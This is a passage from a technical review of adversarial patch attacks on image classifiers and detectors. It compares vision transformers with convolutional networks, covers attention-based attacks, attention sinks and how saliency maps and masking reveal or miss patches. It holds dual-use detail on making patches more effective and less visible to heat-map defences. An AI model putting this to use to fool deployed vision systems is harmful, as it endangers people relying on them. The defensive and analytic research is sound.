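| DeiT-T | 69.4% | 19.8% | 11.7% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 36.0% | 33.7% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
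| DeiT-B, 384 pixels | 82.0% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

The attention term clearly helps against ViT-B, but momentum alone helps about as much, and ViT-T's accuracy falls to almost zero without either. So attackers don't have to target attention to find a very effective patch. Such patches may still change the attention weights indirectly, because changing a token's vector in one layer changes its key in the next.

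Smaller patches are less effective even at this scale. With both improvements, ViT-B's accuracy was 0.1% against a 16-pixel patch, 6.3% against a 12-pixel patch and 50.1% against an 8-pixel patch, which covers a quarter of one square.

### Comparison with convolutional networks

The ResNet-50 in that table did much better than the transformers, but it was also trained differently. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, removed this difference by training pairs of networks in the same way. One such pair, DeiT-small and ResNet-50, have 22 and 25 million weights and correctly classify 79.9% and 78.8% of photographs without a patch. Matching the training is worthwhile because its details can change the result a lot. For one ResNet-18 trained on small pictures, adding a second normalisation technique raised the share of fooled images from 51% to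 71%.

Gu and colleagues replaced whole 16-by-16-pixel squares, either with optimised patterns or with natural corruptions such as noise and blur at the highest severity. The table gives the share of images that each network then got wrong, out of those that both had classified correctly:

| Squares replaced | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|
| 1 adversarial | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2 adversarial | 59.3% | 95.4% |
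| 4 adversarial | 87.2% | 100% |
| 32 corrupted | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 96 corrupted | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| All 196 corrupted | 49.8% | 38.9% |

The transformer therefore tolerates damage better than the ResNet but is easier to attack. Both results follow if attention weights depend on content, because a blurred square can then get a low weight and an optimised one a high weight. The transformer was also more vulnerable to targeted attacks, in which a single square produced a randomly chosen class on 24.9% of images for DeiT-small and 7.4% for ResNet-50.

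A patch's position matters less against a transformer than against a convolutional network. Gu and colleagues found that patches fool ResNets most often near the centre, even when the photograph's main object is in a corner, but fool DeiT about equally often everywhere. When Lovisotto and colleagues moved their patch from the corner to the centre, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 49% to 31%, while ViT-B's stayed below 1%. Central pixels have more paths to a convolutional network's output than pixels near the edge do, whereas in a standard transformer every token can influence every other token in a single layer.

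*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also attacks whole squares. It adds up the attention each square receives in the fifth layer, picks the square with the most, and optimises its pixels to cause an error and to attract attention from the other tokens. Unlike Attention-Fool's, its objective uses the attention weights after softmax. Most of the attack's effect seems to come from replacing a whole square. On DeiT-B, an ordinary attack on a randomly chosen square reduced accuracy to 24.8%, choosing the square by attention lowered this to 22.1%, and adding the attention objective lowered it to 19.0%.

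More informative are their tests with weaker or more scattered changes. These are the accuracies that remained on 2,500 photographs:

| What the attacker may change | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| One square, each value by up to 8/255 | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| One square, each value by up to 128/255 | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| One square, without limit | 6.3% | 24.0% |
| 0.5% of the pixels, anywhere in the picture | 3.6% | 0.2% |

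By these figures, the transformer is the weaker network only when the change is strong and concentrated in a few squares. Part of the reversal may come from training, since Fu and colleagues used the networks' official versions. When Gu and colleagues limited the change to 8/255 in their matched pair, one square still fooled DeiT-small slightly more often than ResNet-50 (4.1% of images against 2.9%). The result in the last row is harder to attribute to training. A scattered attack changes only a few pixels in each square, so it has less control over each token.

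An adversarial frame is in between, because it changes a strip of each of the 52 squares along the edge. Their tokens can draw most of the attention together without high individual scores. If each token's score rose from 0 to 3, the 52 would share 88% of the weight, although the same increase in a single token would give it only 9%. This is only arithmetic, but it suggests one possible explanation for how a thin frame fooled a transformer almost every time in the tests of Alrasheedi and Zhong.

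### Whether attention causes the errors

Gu and colleagues mapped the network's attention using attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each square of the image contributes to the output. On unaltered photographs of a dog, the maps were brightest on the dog's head. The bright area stayed there when they corrupted some squares, but moved to the adversarial patch when they added one. Maps of the network's gradients also shifted towards the patch, but less completely.

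*DRIFT* (2026) found a similar shift in the robot model π0 when it was attacked with a 32-by-32-pixel patch. Without the patch, the area it would cover received 1.7% of the attention from the word "bowl" in the written instruction to pick up a bowl, below the 3.5% expected from the area's size. With the patch, the area received 28% to 33% over the first three steps of a failed attempt.

These measurements show that attention moves to the patch, but it could move there without causing the error. An attention weight is the share of a token's value vector that goes into the weighted sum, so a token whose value vector is close to zero adds almost nothing even at a weight of 99%.

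Stronger evidence comes from an attack that optimises attention alone. Lovisotto and colleagues attacked DETR, an object detector in which a transformer processes the features of a convolutional network. They optimised a patch to attract attention in the transformer's first layer, with no reward for wrong detections. On the version with a ResNet-101, a 64-by-64-pixel patch covering less than 0.64% of the picture cut mean average precision from 54.4% to 2.1%. An ordinary attack on the detector's output reduced it only to 31.8%. Across four versions of DETR and three patch sizes, the attack on attention did more damage than the ordinary one in nine of twelve cases.

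Diverting attention can be enough to make a detector miss objects far from the patch, but it explains less of a targeted attack on a classifier. Withdrawing attention from a banana may stop the network from predicting "banana", but the evidence for "toaster" still has to come through the patch's value vector.

Gu and colleagues also tested MLP-Mixer, which cuts the picture into squares like a vision transformer but mixes them with fixed weights instead of attention. One adversarial square fooled it on 31.4% of images, about as often as it fooled ResNet-50. Swin, which limits attention to small windows, also did about as well as the convolutional networks. This suggests that the vision transformer's weakness comes from attention across the whole picture rather than from cutting the picture into squares, although the designs differ in other ways.

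Gu and colleagues propose smoothed attention as a remedy, which divides every attention score by a temperature T greater than 1 before softmax. With T = 2, a token whose score is 10 above the others is weighted as if it led by 5, so its share of attention falls from 99% to 43%. They report that several temperatures made the transformer more resistant to patches and hardly affected ordinary accuracy. This supports the idea that attention matters, but an attacker who can double the lead to 20 can restore the 99% share.

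A 2025 paper on anomaly detection, also titled *PatchGuard* but unrelated to the defence by Xiang and colleagues, argues on theoretical grounds for spreading attention. It concludes that an attacker needs a larger change to alter a layer's output when each token attends to many others. Some defences change the tokens instead. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), for example, separates out suspicious tokens and transforms them at random.

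### Alignment with the squares

A vision transformer divides an image into squares and first multiplies each pixel value by a learned weight for its position in the square. If a patch moves by one pixel, each of its values is multiplied by a different weight, and a strip of the patch falls into the next square. When Gu and colleagues moved finished patches by one pixel, the patches fooled DeiT-small on only about 0.3% of images. When they moved the patches by 16 pixels, onto the next square, the patches fooled it on about 8%. For DeiT-tiny, the figures were about 2.5% and 29%.

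Gu and colleagues call patches that are moved exactly onto another square highly effective. This is true compared with a one-pixel shift, but a patch on DeiT-small still loses most of its original 61.5%. The pattern inside the square is unchanged, so the loss must come from the rest of the picture or from the position information that the network adds to each token.

A misaligned patch loses much less of its effectiveness if the attacker knows its position in advance. When Gu and colleagues placed 16-pixel patches at random positions and optimised them there, the patches fooled DeiT-small on 47.9% of images.

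A real sticker has to work at positions that nobody knows beforehand. Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, trained a small network to turn random noise into a patch, pasted the patch at random positions, and rewarded the network when the attacked transformer predicted the target class. One patch had to work on all photographs:

| Patch size (share of the picture) | Success on ViT-B/16 | Success on ViT-L/16 | Success on Swin-B |
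|---|---|---|---|
| 48 by 48 pixels (4.6%) | 6.7% | 2.7% | 59.5% |
| 64 by 64 pixels (8.2%) | 69.6% | 64.3% | 96.8% |
| 80 by 80 pixels (12.8%) | 97.1% | 88.7% | 99.6% |

The steep rise for ViT-B may partly reflect how many squares a patch covers completely. At a typical position, misaligned with the grid, a 16-pixel patch covers no squares completely, a 48-pixel patch covers four, a 64-pixel patch nine and an 80-pixel patch 16.

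For this kind of attack, ViT-B looks no weaker than a convolutional network. Shao's earlier universal patch for ResNet-50 covered 10% of the picture and caused the target label on 89% of photographs, about the rate expected for ViT-B from the table. The two patches came from different methods, so the comparison is rough. Still, the transformer's large disadvantage comes from tests with one or a few squares, usually aligned exactly, and an attacker with a printed sticker can't count on alignment.

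Swin's practice of computing attention in small windows protected it well against a single aligned square, but Swin-B was by far the easiest network for Shao to fool. The comparison of designs therefore doesn't show that small windows protect against patches in general. A 48-pixel patch may fill so much of a window that the other tokens there can do little to outweigh it.

Other detectors use deformable attention, in which each token takes information from only a few sampled locations, so a patch can't attract every query in the way described above. According to *Corrupting Attention* (2026), attackers adapted by using one patch to redirect the sampling towards a second patch that carries the harmful pattern.

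### Attention sinks without an attack

Transformers also give a few tokens an unusually large share of attention even without an attack. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an attention sink as a token that carries little information but gets a disproportionate share of attention. In vision transformers, sinks tend to be plain background squares. A common explanation is that each query's attention weights must add up to 1, so when a query matches nothing in the picture, its weight must still go somewhere.

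Many sinks are also high-norm tokens, whose vectors are much longer than those of other tokens. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced these tokens in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The tokens appear after the sixth layer, and fewer than ten neurons seem to cause most of the effect. When the researchers copied the high activity of such neurons to another token and set it to zero elsewhere, the long vector and the attention moved to that token.

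A token can attract a lot of attention without having an unusually long vector. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) reports such tokens in one version of DINOv2, a widely used image encoder. It also reports tokens with unusually long vectors in small versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT3 but not in the small version of DINOv2, so a network's size alone doesn't determine whether it has them.

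In both a sink and a successful patch, one key gets high scores from many queries, and *Corrupting Attention* describes the patch's token as a sink that belongs to the attacker. But a patch that supplies the evidence for a wrong class is not a sink as Su and colleagues define it, because its token contributes heavily to the answer.

Jiang and colleagues used this difference as a defence. High-norm tokens lose most of the information about their own square and hold information about the whole picture. The researchers took about 1,000 photographs with misleading words written on them, located the writing, and moved the high-norm activity onto those squares. The share of photographs on which CLIP chose the written word fell from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as when they covered the writing with a plain colour. So a token can attract attention while passing on almost nothing of what an attacker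 put in its square.

There seems to be no published test of whether adversarial patches work by triggering the same neurons that create high-norm tokens. The closest experiments use attacks other than patches. *Mirage in the Eyes* (2025) optimised changes to an image so that a multimodal language model would form a sink while writing its answer, which made it describe things that weren't there. This shows that attackers can use sinks, but these sinks were among the language model's tokens.

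Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, suspected that attacks on larger encoders exploit massive activations, the extremely large entries in some token vectors. They tested eight versions of DINOv2 with full-image perturbations of up to 8/255, which cut ImageNet accuracy to below 1% in every version. Four versions had registers, extra tokens that hold high-norm activity outside the image tokens, but did no better than the other four. Adding ten trained tokens that the attacker didn't know about raised accuracy under attack to between 31% and 70%. The researchers suspected massive activations because the larger models gained the most, but larger models could benefit more for other reasons.

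Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Spike*, provide evidence that such an activation does not do harm by itself. They studied 25 models that answer questions about images, ten of which sometimes developed massive activations on image tokens. In nine of those ten, changing each colour value by no more than 1/255 was enough to create or remove one. The models' yes-or-no answers stayed the same in 93% to 100% of attempts. In most of these models, a massive activation almost always comes with an attention sink, so a new sink evidently doesn't have to change the answer.

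They also found that massive activations mostly develop on the image tokens least similar to the rest of the picture. An adversarial patch could well produce such tokens, though in OpenCLIP and DINOv2 high-norm tokens tend to appear in squares that closely resemble their neighbours. Running patched images through an encoder such as OpenCLIP and recording the neurons that Jiang and colleagues identified would show whether the two phenomena share a mechanism. The fooling rates for single squares come mainly from ViT and DeiT, which are about six years old, and comparable tests on DINOv2 or newer encoders seem to be missing.

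## What saliency maps show when a patch or frame is present

Researchers usually draw saliency maps to find out which parts of a picture mattered to a network. Unlike attention weights, these maps are not limited to transformers. Two tests on patched pictures used different kinds of map, which measure different things, and their results seem to contradict each other. In one, 76% of the map's total value lay inside the patch. In the other, the most active region overlapped the patch in at most 5.4% of pictures.

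### Three ways to draw a map

The simplest map is the input gradient, which attackers also use to make patches. Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2021), in *Jujutsu*, define it for a class c and a picture x as the derivative of the class's output with respect to the picture. With the logit as the output, this is

M(c) = ∂z(c)/∂x

Gu and colleagues add up the absolute values of a pixel's three entries, one per colour, to get its brightness on the map. A pixel is bright if a tiny change to it would move the logit a lot, in either direction.

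Grad-CAM uses the last feature grid of a convolutional network instead of the pixels. Let A(k, i) be the value of channel k at position i, and let Z be the number of positions. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, give the calculation in two steps. The first step averages the gradient of the logit over all positions i, which gives each channel a single weight:

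α(k, c) = 1/Z Σ ∂z(c)/∂A(k, i)

The second step multiplies every channel by its weight and adds up the channels k at each position:

G(c, i) = max(0, Σ α(k, c) A(k, i))

The results form a heatmap, which the software stretches to the size of the picture. The maximum removes negative totals, so the map shows only evidence for the class.

Occlusion produces a saliency map without using gradients. The researcher slides a small black box across the image and records how far a class's score falls at each position. The map shows the most heat where the score falls most.

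All three maps explain one class at a time, and the choice of class can change the result completely. When a patch makes a network classify the photograph of a banana as a toaster, a good map for "toaster" should be brightest on the patch, and a good map for "banana" should be brightest on the banana. Both maps would be correct, so there is no single answer to where the network "looks".

Liang, Li and Huang (2021), in *We Can Always Catch You*, studied patches that hide people from the object detector YOLO. They expected the patch to count against the class "person", but in their Grad-CAM maps for that class, most of the hottest points lay on the patch.

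YOLO multiplies the class probability by an object score, which estimates whether a box contains any object, and the attackers had trained the patch to lower the object score. For 50.3% of the patch's pixels, the change that lowers this score also raises the heat for "person", compared with 7.9% of ordinary pixels. The map was therefore accurate about the class probability, but the patch worked by lowering the object score.

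### Sensitivity and contribution

The input gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if a region changed slightly, while Grad-CAM and occlusion are meant to measure the region's contribution to the current output.

Suppose a toy network's last grid of activations has one channel and two positions. The first position lies under a patch and has an activation of 100. The second lies on the photographed object and has an activation of 5. The toaster logit is the average of the two activations, 52.5.

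Raising either activation by 1 raises the logit by 0.5, so the gradient is 0.5 at both positions. Grad-CAM averages the two gradients to get a channel weight of 0.5, then multiplies each activation by that weight. The heat is 50 under the patch and 2.5 on the object, so the patch gets 95% of the heat even though the logit is equally sensitive to both positions.

The same calculation works for ResNet-50, where the logit is an average of the local evidence at 49 positions. The gradient of z(c) with respect to channel k is w(k, c)/49 at every position, so averaging the gradients changes nothing. The heat at position i is then

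G(c, i) = max(0, w(c) · f(i))/49

The value at each position in a ResNet-50 saliency map is the local evidence for class c, without the constant b(c), divided by 49 and with negative values set to zero. Very high values over a patch are therefore the same finding as the extremely high local scores that Xiang and colleagues plotted for patched images.

According to *Soft-CAM* (2025), the original method, CAM, used the classifier's own weights in this way, and Grad-CAM extended it to networks with several layers after the grid, such as VGG. In those networks the gradient can vary by position, and averaging it can lose information.

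Even on ResNet-50, the heat in a saliency map belongs to positions on the grid, which are not the same as regions of the picture. A small patch strongly influences positions well beyond its edges, so the map can show heat outside the patch.

The way attackers make patches could also make sensitivity differ from contribution. An attacker changes the patch's pixels until further changes gain little, so a fully optimised patch could contribute a great deal even though small changes to it hardly matter. This probably holds only roughly in practice, because attackers often stop early and pixel values run into their limits. A universal patch is also a compromise between many photographs, so it need not be optimal for any one of them.

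### Heat on the patch

Żołna and colleagues drew Grad-CAM maps for ResNet-50 and found that adding an adversarial frame to a photograph moved the highlighted region from the objects to the border.

These pictures come without measurements, and the maps are too coarse to separate the frame from the outermost part of the photograph. With a frame three pixels wide, ResNet-50's last grid has 8 by 8 positions, each about 29 pixels from the next. Because 28 of the 64 positions lie along the edge, even a uniform map would have 44% of its heat there. But the heat was elsewhere in the same photographs before the frame was added, and on this network it represents actual contributions to the logit.

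For patches, Subramanya and colleagues measured the effect with the energy ratio, the share of a heatmap's total value that falls inside the patch. They pasted the patch in a corner, where it seldom touched the main object. It measured 64 by 64 pixels and covered 8.2% of the picture, so a uniform heatmap would have an energy ratio of 8.2%.

The main test used VGG19 and all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, with a separate patch for each. In the targeted attack, each photograph had a randomly chosen target class, which the patch produced 99.98% of the time. The map explained the target class in targeted attacks and the network's current answer in untargeted ones. Smaller tests used other networks:

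| Network | Attack | Map | Energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | targeted | Grad-CAM | 76.26% |
| VGG19 | untargeted | Grad-CAM | 50.87% |
| ResNet-34 | targeted | Grad-CAM | 61.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | targeted | Grad-CAM | 71.3% |
| GAIN | targeted | Grad-CAM | 37.90% |
| GAIN | targeted | occlusion | 80.44% |

GAIN is a version of VGG19 trained with object outlines to make its Grad-CAM maps more accurate. It recognises the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, a dataset in which a photograph can contain several labelled objects.

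In every row, the patch's share of the heat is far larger than its share of the image. Its position in a corner does not explain this. In another test on VGG19, a patch in the top left corner had 76.96% of the heat, while the top right corner of the same pictures had 1.65%.

The lower figure for untargeted attacks is probably due to the classes they produce. A random target such as "soccer ball" usually has no support in a photograph of a bulldog, so the patch has to supply nearly all the evidence. An untargeted attack can succeed by changing the prediction to another breed of dog. The dog in the picture is then also evidence for the wrong class, so some of the saliency falls on it.

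For the same reason, a patch can cause the error without receiving all of the heat. Suppose the dog contributes 6 to the wrong breed's logit, the patch adds 5, and the network would have answered correctly without the patch. More than half of the evidence for the wrong answer still comes from the dog. Subramanya and colleagues argue that a reliable map must highlight the patch, because nothing else in the picture has changed. They are right that the patch caused the change, but a map of contributions has to account for the whole logit, including the part that was there before the patch was added.

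The energy ratio also doesn't measure how strong the evidence is, because it divides every map by its own total. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) notes that a Grad-CAM map of a failed attack still shows the regions that support the target class, even though that support was too weak to make the classifier predict it. The paper uses Grad-CAM only to locate evidence and cautions that it doesn't establish what caused the result.

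The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) reports that saliency often clusters densely around a local attack, whereas larger parts of an unaltered image affect the output. It adds that real objects can also be very bright in a saliency map, so a bright spot alone doesn't show that a patch is present.

### Gradients mostly outside the patch

Karmon and colleagues used a different kind of map, which led them to doubt that their patches were salient. They took a patched picture and changed all of its pixels, a small gradient step at a time, until the network gave the original answer again. The map is the sum of the absolute changes at each pixel, so it shows where the gradient steps changed the picture most to undo the attack. They made a second version by taking steps away from the target class instead of towards the original one.

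In a photograph of a killer whale that the network called a baseball, many of the changes fell inside the patch, but many others accented the whale's body. In a photograph of a sports car that the network called an iPod with 98% confidence, the changes accented the front of the car, and hardly any fell inside the patch. Hardly any fell inside the patch when the researchers moved that picture away from "iPod", either.

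They then repeated the test on 2,800 pictures, made by placing each of 28 universal patches in the bottom right corner of 100 photographs. For each map, they found the most active 42-by-42-pixel square, the same size as the patch, and checked whether it overlapped the patch. They picked the square either by its largest single value or by its sum:

| Patch values | Direction of the changes | Overlap, by largest value | Overlap, by sum |
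|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | towards original class | 0.4% | 0.15% |
| Unrestricted | away from target class | 0.5% | 0.13% |
| Valid colours | towards original class | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Valid colours | away from target class | 0.7% | 5.2% |

If the most active square were placed at random, it would overlap the patch about 2.6% of the time. A 299-by-299-pixel picture has 258 × 258 possible squares of this size, and 42 × 42 of them overlap a patch in the corner. The two highest figures are about twice the chance rate, and the other six are well below it.

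A better comparison than chance would be how often the most active square falls in that corner when there is no patch, because objects in ImageNet photographs are mostly near the centre and corners tend to be plain. Karmon and colleagues don't report this. Their test is also strict, since a patch that was the second most active region in every picture would still score zero.

Gu and colleagues avoided this problem by also measuring what share of the whole gradient falls inside the patch. They chose the plain input gradient because it works the same way on any network, whereas most other saliency methods were designed for convolutional networks. Grad-CAM, for example, requires a grid of features. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) describes the usual workaround for transformers, which is to take the token vectors from a normalisation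 layer in the last block and rearrange them into a grid.

The results for ResNet-50 and DeiT-small, a matched pair of networks, were:

| Network | Patch side (pixels) | Share of the area | Share of gradient, true class | Share of gradient, wrong class | Largest value in the patch, wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16 | 0.51% | 0.42% | 0.55% | 0.25% of cases |
| ResNet-50 | 32 | 2.0% | 1.40% | 2.08% | 0.61% of cases |
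| DeiT-small | 16 | 0.51% | 1.98% | 2.21% | 9.63% of cases |
| DeiT-small | 32 | 2.0% | 5.33% | 6.31% | 12.53% of cases |

On ResNet-50, the patch's share of the gradient for the wrong class is almost exactly its share of the image area. A purely additive network with evenly spread weights would give the same result, however large the patch's contribution was. On DeiT-small, the patch's share of the gradient is three to four times its share of the area, but about 94% to 98% of the gradient still lies outside the patch.

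The saliency maps are broadly consistent with these numbers. Adding the patch hardly changes ResNet-50's map, but DeiT-small's gains a second bright area at the patch.

### How far the results can be reconciled

The papers' different choices of class explain little of their disagreement. When Karmon and colleagues moved pictures away from the target class, they were studying the same class that Subramanya and colleagues used for their targeted maps, yet the patch was still rarely the most active region. In the table from Gu and colleagues, the patch always gets more of the gradient for the wrong class than for the true one, as expected, but the difference is small (0.55% against 0.42% on ResNet-50 with a 16-pixel patch).

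The network's design makes a larger difference. With the same kind of map, patch size and class, the patch's share of the gradient was four times as large on DeiT-small as on ResNet-50. A plausible reason is that a small change to the patch's token also changes its attention weights.

The kind of map matters most. The patches differed in size, so it helps to compare the average brightness of a pixel inside the patch with that of a pixel outside it:

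| Network | Map | Brightness inside the patch, relative to outside |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | 36 times |
| ResNet-34 | Grad-CAM | 18 times |
| DeiT-small | input gradient | 4.4 times |
| ResNet-50 | input gradient | 1.1 times |
| ResNet-18 | input gradient | 0.7 times |

These ratios are calculated from the published shares for the wrong class. The Grad-CAM shares come from targeted attacks, and the gradient shares come from 16-pixel patches. ResNet-34's Grad-CAM map is concentrated on the patch, but the gradient maps of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which have the same basic design, are not. This fits the toy network, in which a patch supplies most of the evidence even though the output isn't especially sensitive to changes in it.

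The comparison is still indirect, because none of these researchers drew both maps for the same patch on the same network. The patches for the Grad-CAM tests were 16 times as large as the 16-pixel ones and aimed at a random class, while the patches for the gradient tests could cause any error. A larger patch may look hotter for reasons unrelated to the choice of map.

The distinction between sensitivity and contribution doesn't explain one result. Chen and colleagues successfully used gradients to locate universal patches on ResNet-50. They averaged the gradient of the predicted class over several noisy copies of the picture, then smoothed the map by replacing each value with the average of the surrounding 51-by-51-pixel area. A box around the brightest point, covering about 20% of the picture, contained enough of the patch to produce the same wrong class on two other photographs in 93% to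 99.7% of attacks, depending on the patch's size.

This is partly because gradients vary a lot from pixel to pixel, so the maximum can fall on a single bright pixel outside the patch. In a separate test with larger patches, leaving out the smoothing lowered detection from 98.4% to 91.9%. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because Karmon and colleagues also summed the values over whole squares, and the most active square still missed the patch at least about 95% of the time.

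The patches that Chen and colleagues located this way covered 5% to 7% of the picture, compared with 2% for those of Karmon and colleagues, and had to produce the target class at random positions. The two groups also used different networks. When Chen and colleagues tried untargeted attacks, they could locate the patch from their map in only a little over 68% of cases. So a patch that dominates the prediction may well stand out in a gradient map if the patch is large enough and the map is smooth enough. Nobody seems to have established which of these differences matters.

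### Heat where the network can't see

Grad-CAM has faults that bear on the high energy ratios. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) modified a network similar to VGG16 by permanently setting to zero the weights that connect the lower 9 of the 14 rows in its last grid to the following layers. As a result, nothing in the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the picture, could affect the answer. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% for a version without the restriction.

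They then made two sets of 100 pictures, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the invisible lower part. A correct map should have no heat on the second animal. They measured the heat there by dividing the L2 norm of its values by the L2 norm of the whole map. Grad-CAM gave 22.7% on one set and 21.6% on the other. Five related methods gave between 18.5% and 32.7%, and EigenCAM, which ignores the class, gave more than 50%.

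This measure is not an energy ratio. A uniform map would score 49% on it, so Grad-CAM put less heat in the invisible area than elsewhere, but it still put some on pixels that could not have contributed to the classifier's output.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues trace the problem to the single, averaged weight that Grad-CAM gives each channel. That weight applies at every position, even though the later layers may use the channel at one position and ignore it at another. They also prove, for a simple network with random weights and more than 20 filters, that the expected heat is positive wherever the image activates the filters, even if the rest of the network can't use that part of the image.

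HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position, scored 0.0%. But its map was blank over the bottom 61% of the picture, although pixels in more than half of that area could influence the network's answer. They did so through grid positions higher up, so the map showed their influence too high in the picture.

These faults can affect the VGG19 figures, because VGG19 has three layers after its last grid, and those layers can treat each position differently. ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 average their grids and then apply one layer, so the gradient is the same at every position and using one weight for all positions loses nothing. The patch still had 61.9% and 71.3% of the heat on those two networks, so the finding that patches dominate Grad-CAM maps doesn't depend on this fault.

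The fault could explain some stranger results on GAIN, which is based on VGG19. For the same network and kind of attack, Grad-CAM placed 37.90% of the heat on the patch and occlusion placed 80.44% there, although both methods are supposed to measure contribution. Subramanya and colleagues also made ordinary universal patches for each of GAIN's 20 classes. The energy ratio averaged about 70% and reached 98.2% for "tv", but it was 16.9% for "horse", 1.1% for "plant" and 0.0% for "bus". The "bus" patch still produced its target class 92.6% of the time, and the "plant" patch 98.7%.

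Such a patch could disappear from the Grad-CAM map. Suppose one channel has an activation of 100 under the patch and 5 at each of three other positions, and the gradient of the "bus" logit is +1 under the patch and −1 at the other three. The patch then adds 100 to the logit, and the other positions subtract 15 in total. Grad-CAM multiplies the patch's activation by the average gradient, −0.5, and cuts the resulting −50 off at zero, whereas HiResCAM would give the patch's position a value of 100.

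It is not known whether this happened with the "bus" patch. The patch may instead have changed how the network processed the rest of the scene, so that the evidence for "bus" really was at other positions. Occlusion and HiResCAM maps for these patches would help distinguish the two explanations. In either case, a patch can succeed while showing very little heat on a Grad-CAM map, so a cool region is not necessarily harmless.

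### Maps that barely depend on the class

According to *CASE* (2025), many Grad-CAM-style methods produce nearly identical maps for different classes. If the maps for "toaster" and "banana" are both hottest on the patch, that heat doesn't show that the patch supports "toaster" in particular.

Patched images may be especially prone to this. Yu and colleagues found that a patch produces very long feature vectors, and Grad-CAM multiplies those vectors by the weights of whatever class the researcher chooses. Any class whose weights match the vectors even slightly could then get a hot spot on the patch. On a network such as ResNet-34, the hot spot would be a real contribution to that class's logit, but it would not explain why the network classified the image as a toaster. Subramanya and colleagues report energy ratios only for the class that the attack produced, without comparing them with those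 for an unrelated class.

Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) raise a related objection in *DiffGradCAM*. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but Grad-CAM explains a single logit. If a region adds 10 to every logit, the prediction doesn't change, but Grad-CAM still highlights the region strongly.

Their remedy is to replace the logit in the Grad-CAM formula with the difference between it and the other logits. The resulting map depends heavily on which other logits are subtracted. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, subtracting the average of all the other logits gave almost the same maps as Grad-CAM, with a mean squared difference below 0.001 on maps scaled from 0 to 1. Subtracting only the largest of the other logits gave a mean squared difference of about 0.09 on ResNet-50, or a typical gap of 0.3 at each point.

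For a patched photograph, the second version would show what supports "toaster" over "banana", if banana is the runner-up. This is closer to what people usually want to know about an attack. Piland and colleagues didn't try it on patches, but the formula applies to any of the networks in the tests above.

They also showed that a network can produce misleading maps on an unaltered picture. They retrained four ImageNet networks for one epoch to place the maps' heat around the edge of the grid. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM maps changed about four times as much as the maps based on the average difference, but on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, they changed slightly less. In a smaller test on photographs of eyes, a network trained to put its heat at the edge was about as accurate as one trained with human guidance (97.7% against 97.2%).

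Heat along the border alone therefore does not show that an adversarial frame is at work. Żołna and colleagues' pictures are more convincing because they compare the same photographs on the same network before and after the frame was added. Similarly, *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) points out that a map can cover an object neatly even if the network relied on the background.

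## What happens when the patch is masked

A heatmap suggests that a region affected a network's answer, but covering the region and running the network again tests this more directly. If the network then gives the correct label, the error depended on whatever was covered, even if the heatmap barely highlighted it.

The result is harder to interpret when the right label doesn't return. Chen and colleagues describe a photograph of a drumstick that a network classified as a toaster because of a patch. After they masked the patch, the network classified the image as a monitor. The patch had evidently caused the "toaster" label, but masking it did not reveal the part of the drumstick underneath. When a generative network filled the gap with plausible content, the label became "drumstick". So if the wrong label disappears, the patch probably caused it, but the right label may return only if enough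 of the object is still visible.

### Removing a patch at a known position

In *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, Hayes (2018) treated patches like watermarks, which software can remove by filling the area with colours from its surroundings. In one test, Hayes gave the software the patch's exact location. The software replaced the patch from the edge inwards, computing each missing pixel from known pixels nearby, so nothing of the patch remained.

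On VGG-19, removing the patch and filling in the gap undid 97.1% of successful attacks when a toaster patch covered 2% of the picture, and 66.2% when it covered 25%. Since no trace of the patch was left, the remaining errors must come from the missing part of the photograph. Hayes also made image-specific patches of three strengths, ranging from barely causing an error to giving the target class 99% confidence. When these covered 25% of the picture, removal undid 68.5% of the attacks at every strength, as expected, since the filled-in picture doesn't depend on what the patch looked like.

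### Finding the patch by its heat

A real defender doesn't know where the patch is. Hayes's second method looks for it with guided backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient that discards negative signals. The method keeps the hottest pixels, closes small gaps between them, drops areas that are too small, and blacks out the rest. The table gives the share of successful attacks on VGG-19 that each method undid. The "weak" patches are image-specific ones whose training stopped as soon as the network made any error:

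| Share of the picture | Toaster patch, position known | Toaster patch, found by heat | Weak patch, position known | Weak patch, found by heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 97.1% | 95.9% | 99.0% | 63.0% |
| 5% | 92.1% | 76.1% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| 10% | 88.7% | 53.8% | 88.0% | 30.1% |
| 25% | 66.2% | 9.0% | 68.5% | 13.6% |

The weak patches are the clearest evidence that a patch can cause an error without standing out much on the heat map. When the patch covered 2% of the picture, removing it corrected 99% of the errors, so the patch had caused nearly all of them, but the heat-based method corrected only 63%. Hayes explains that the method relies on strong gradients, which weak attacks don't produce. Part of the gap may also come from blacking out the area instead of filling it in.

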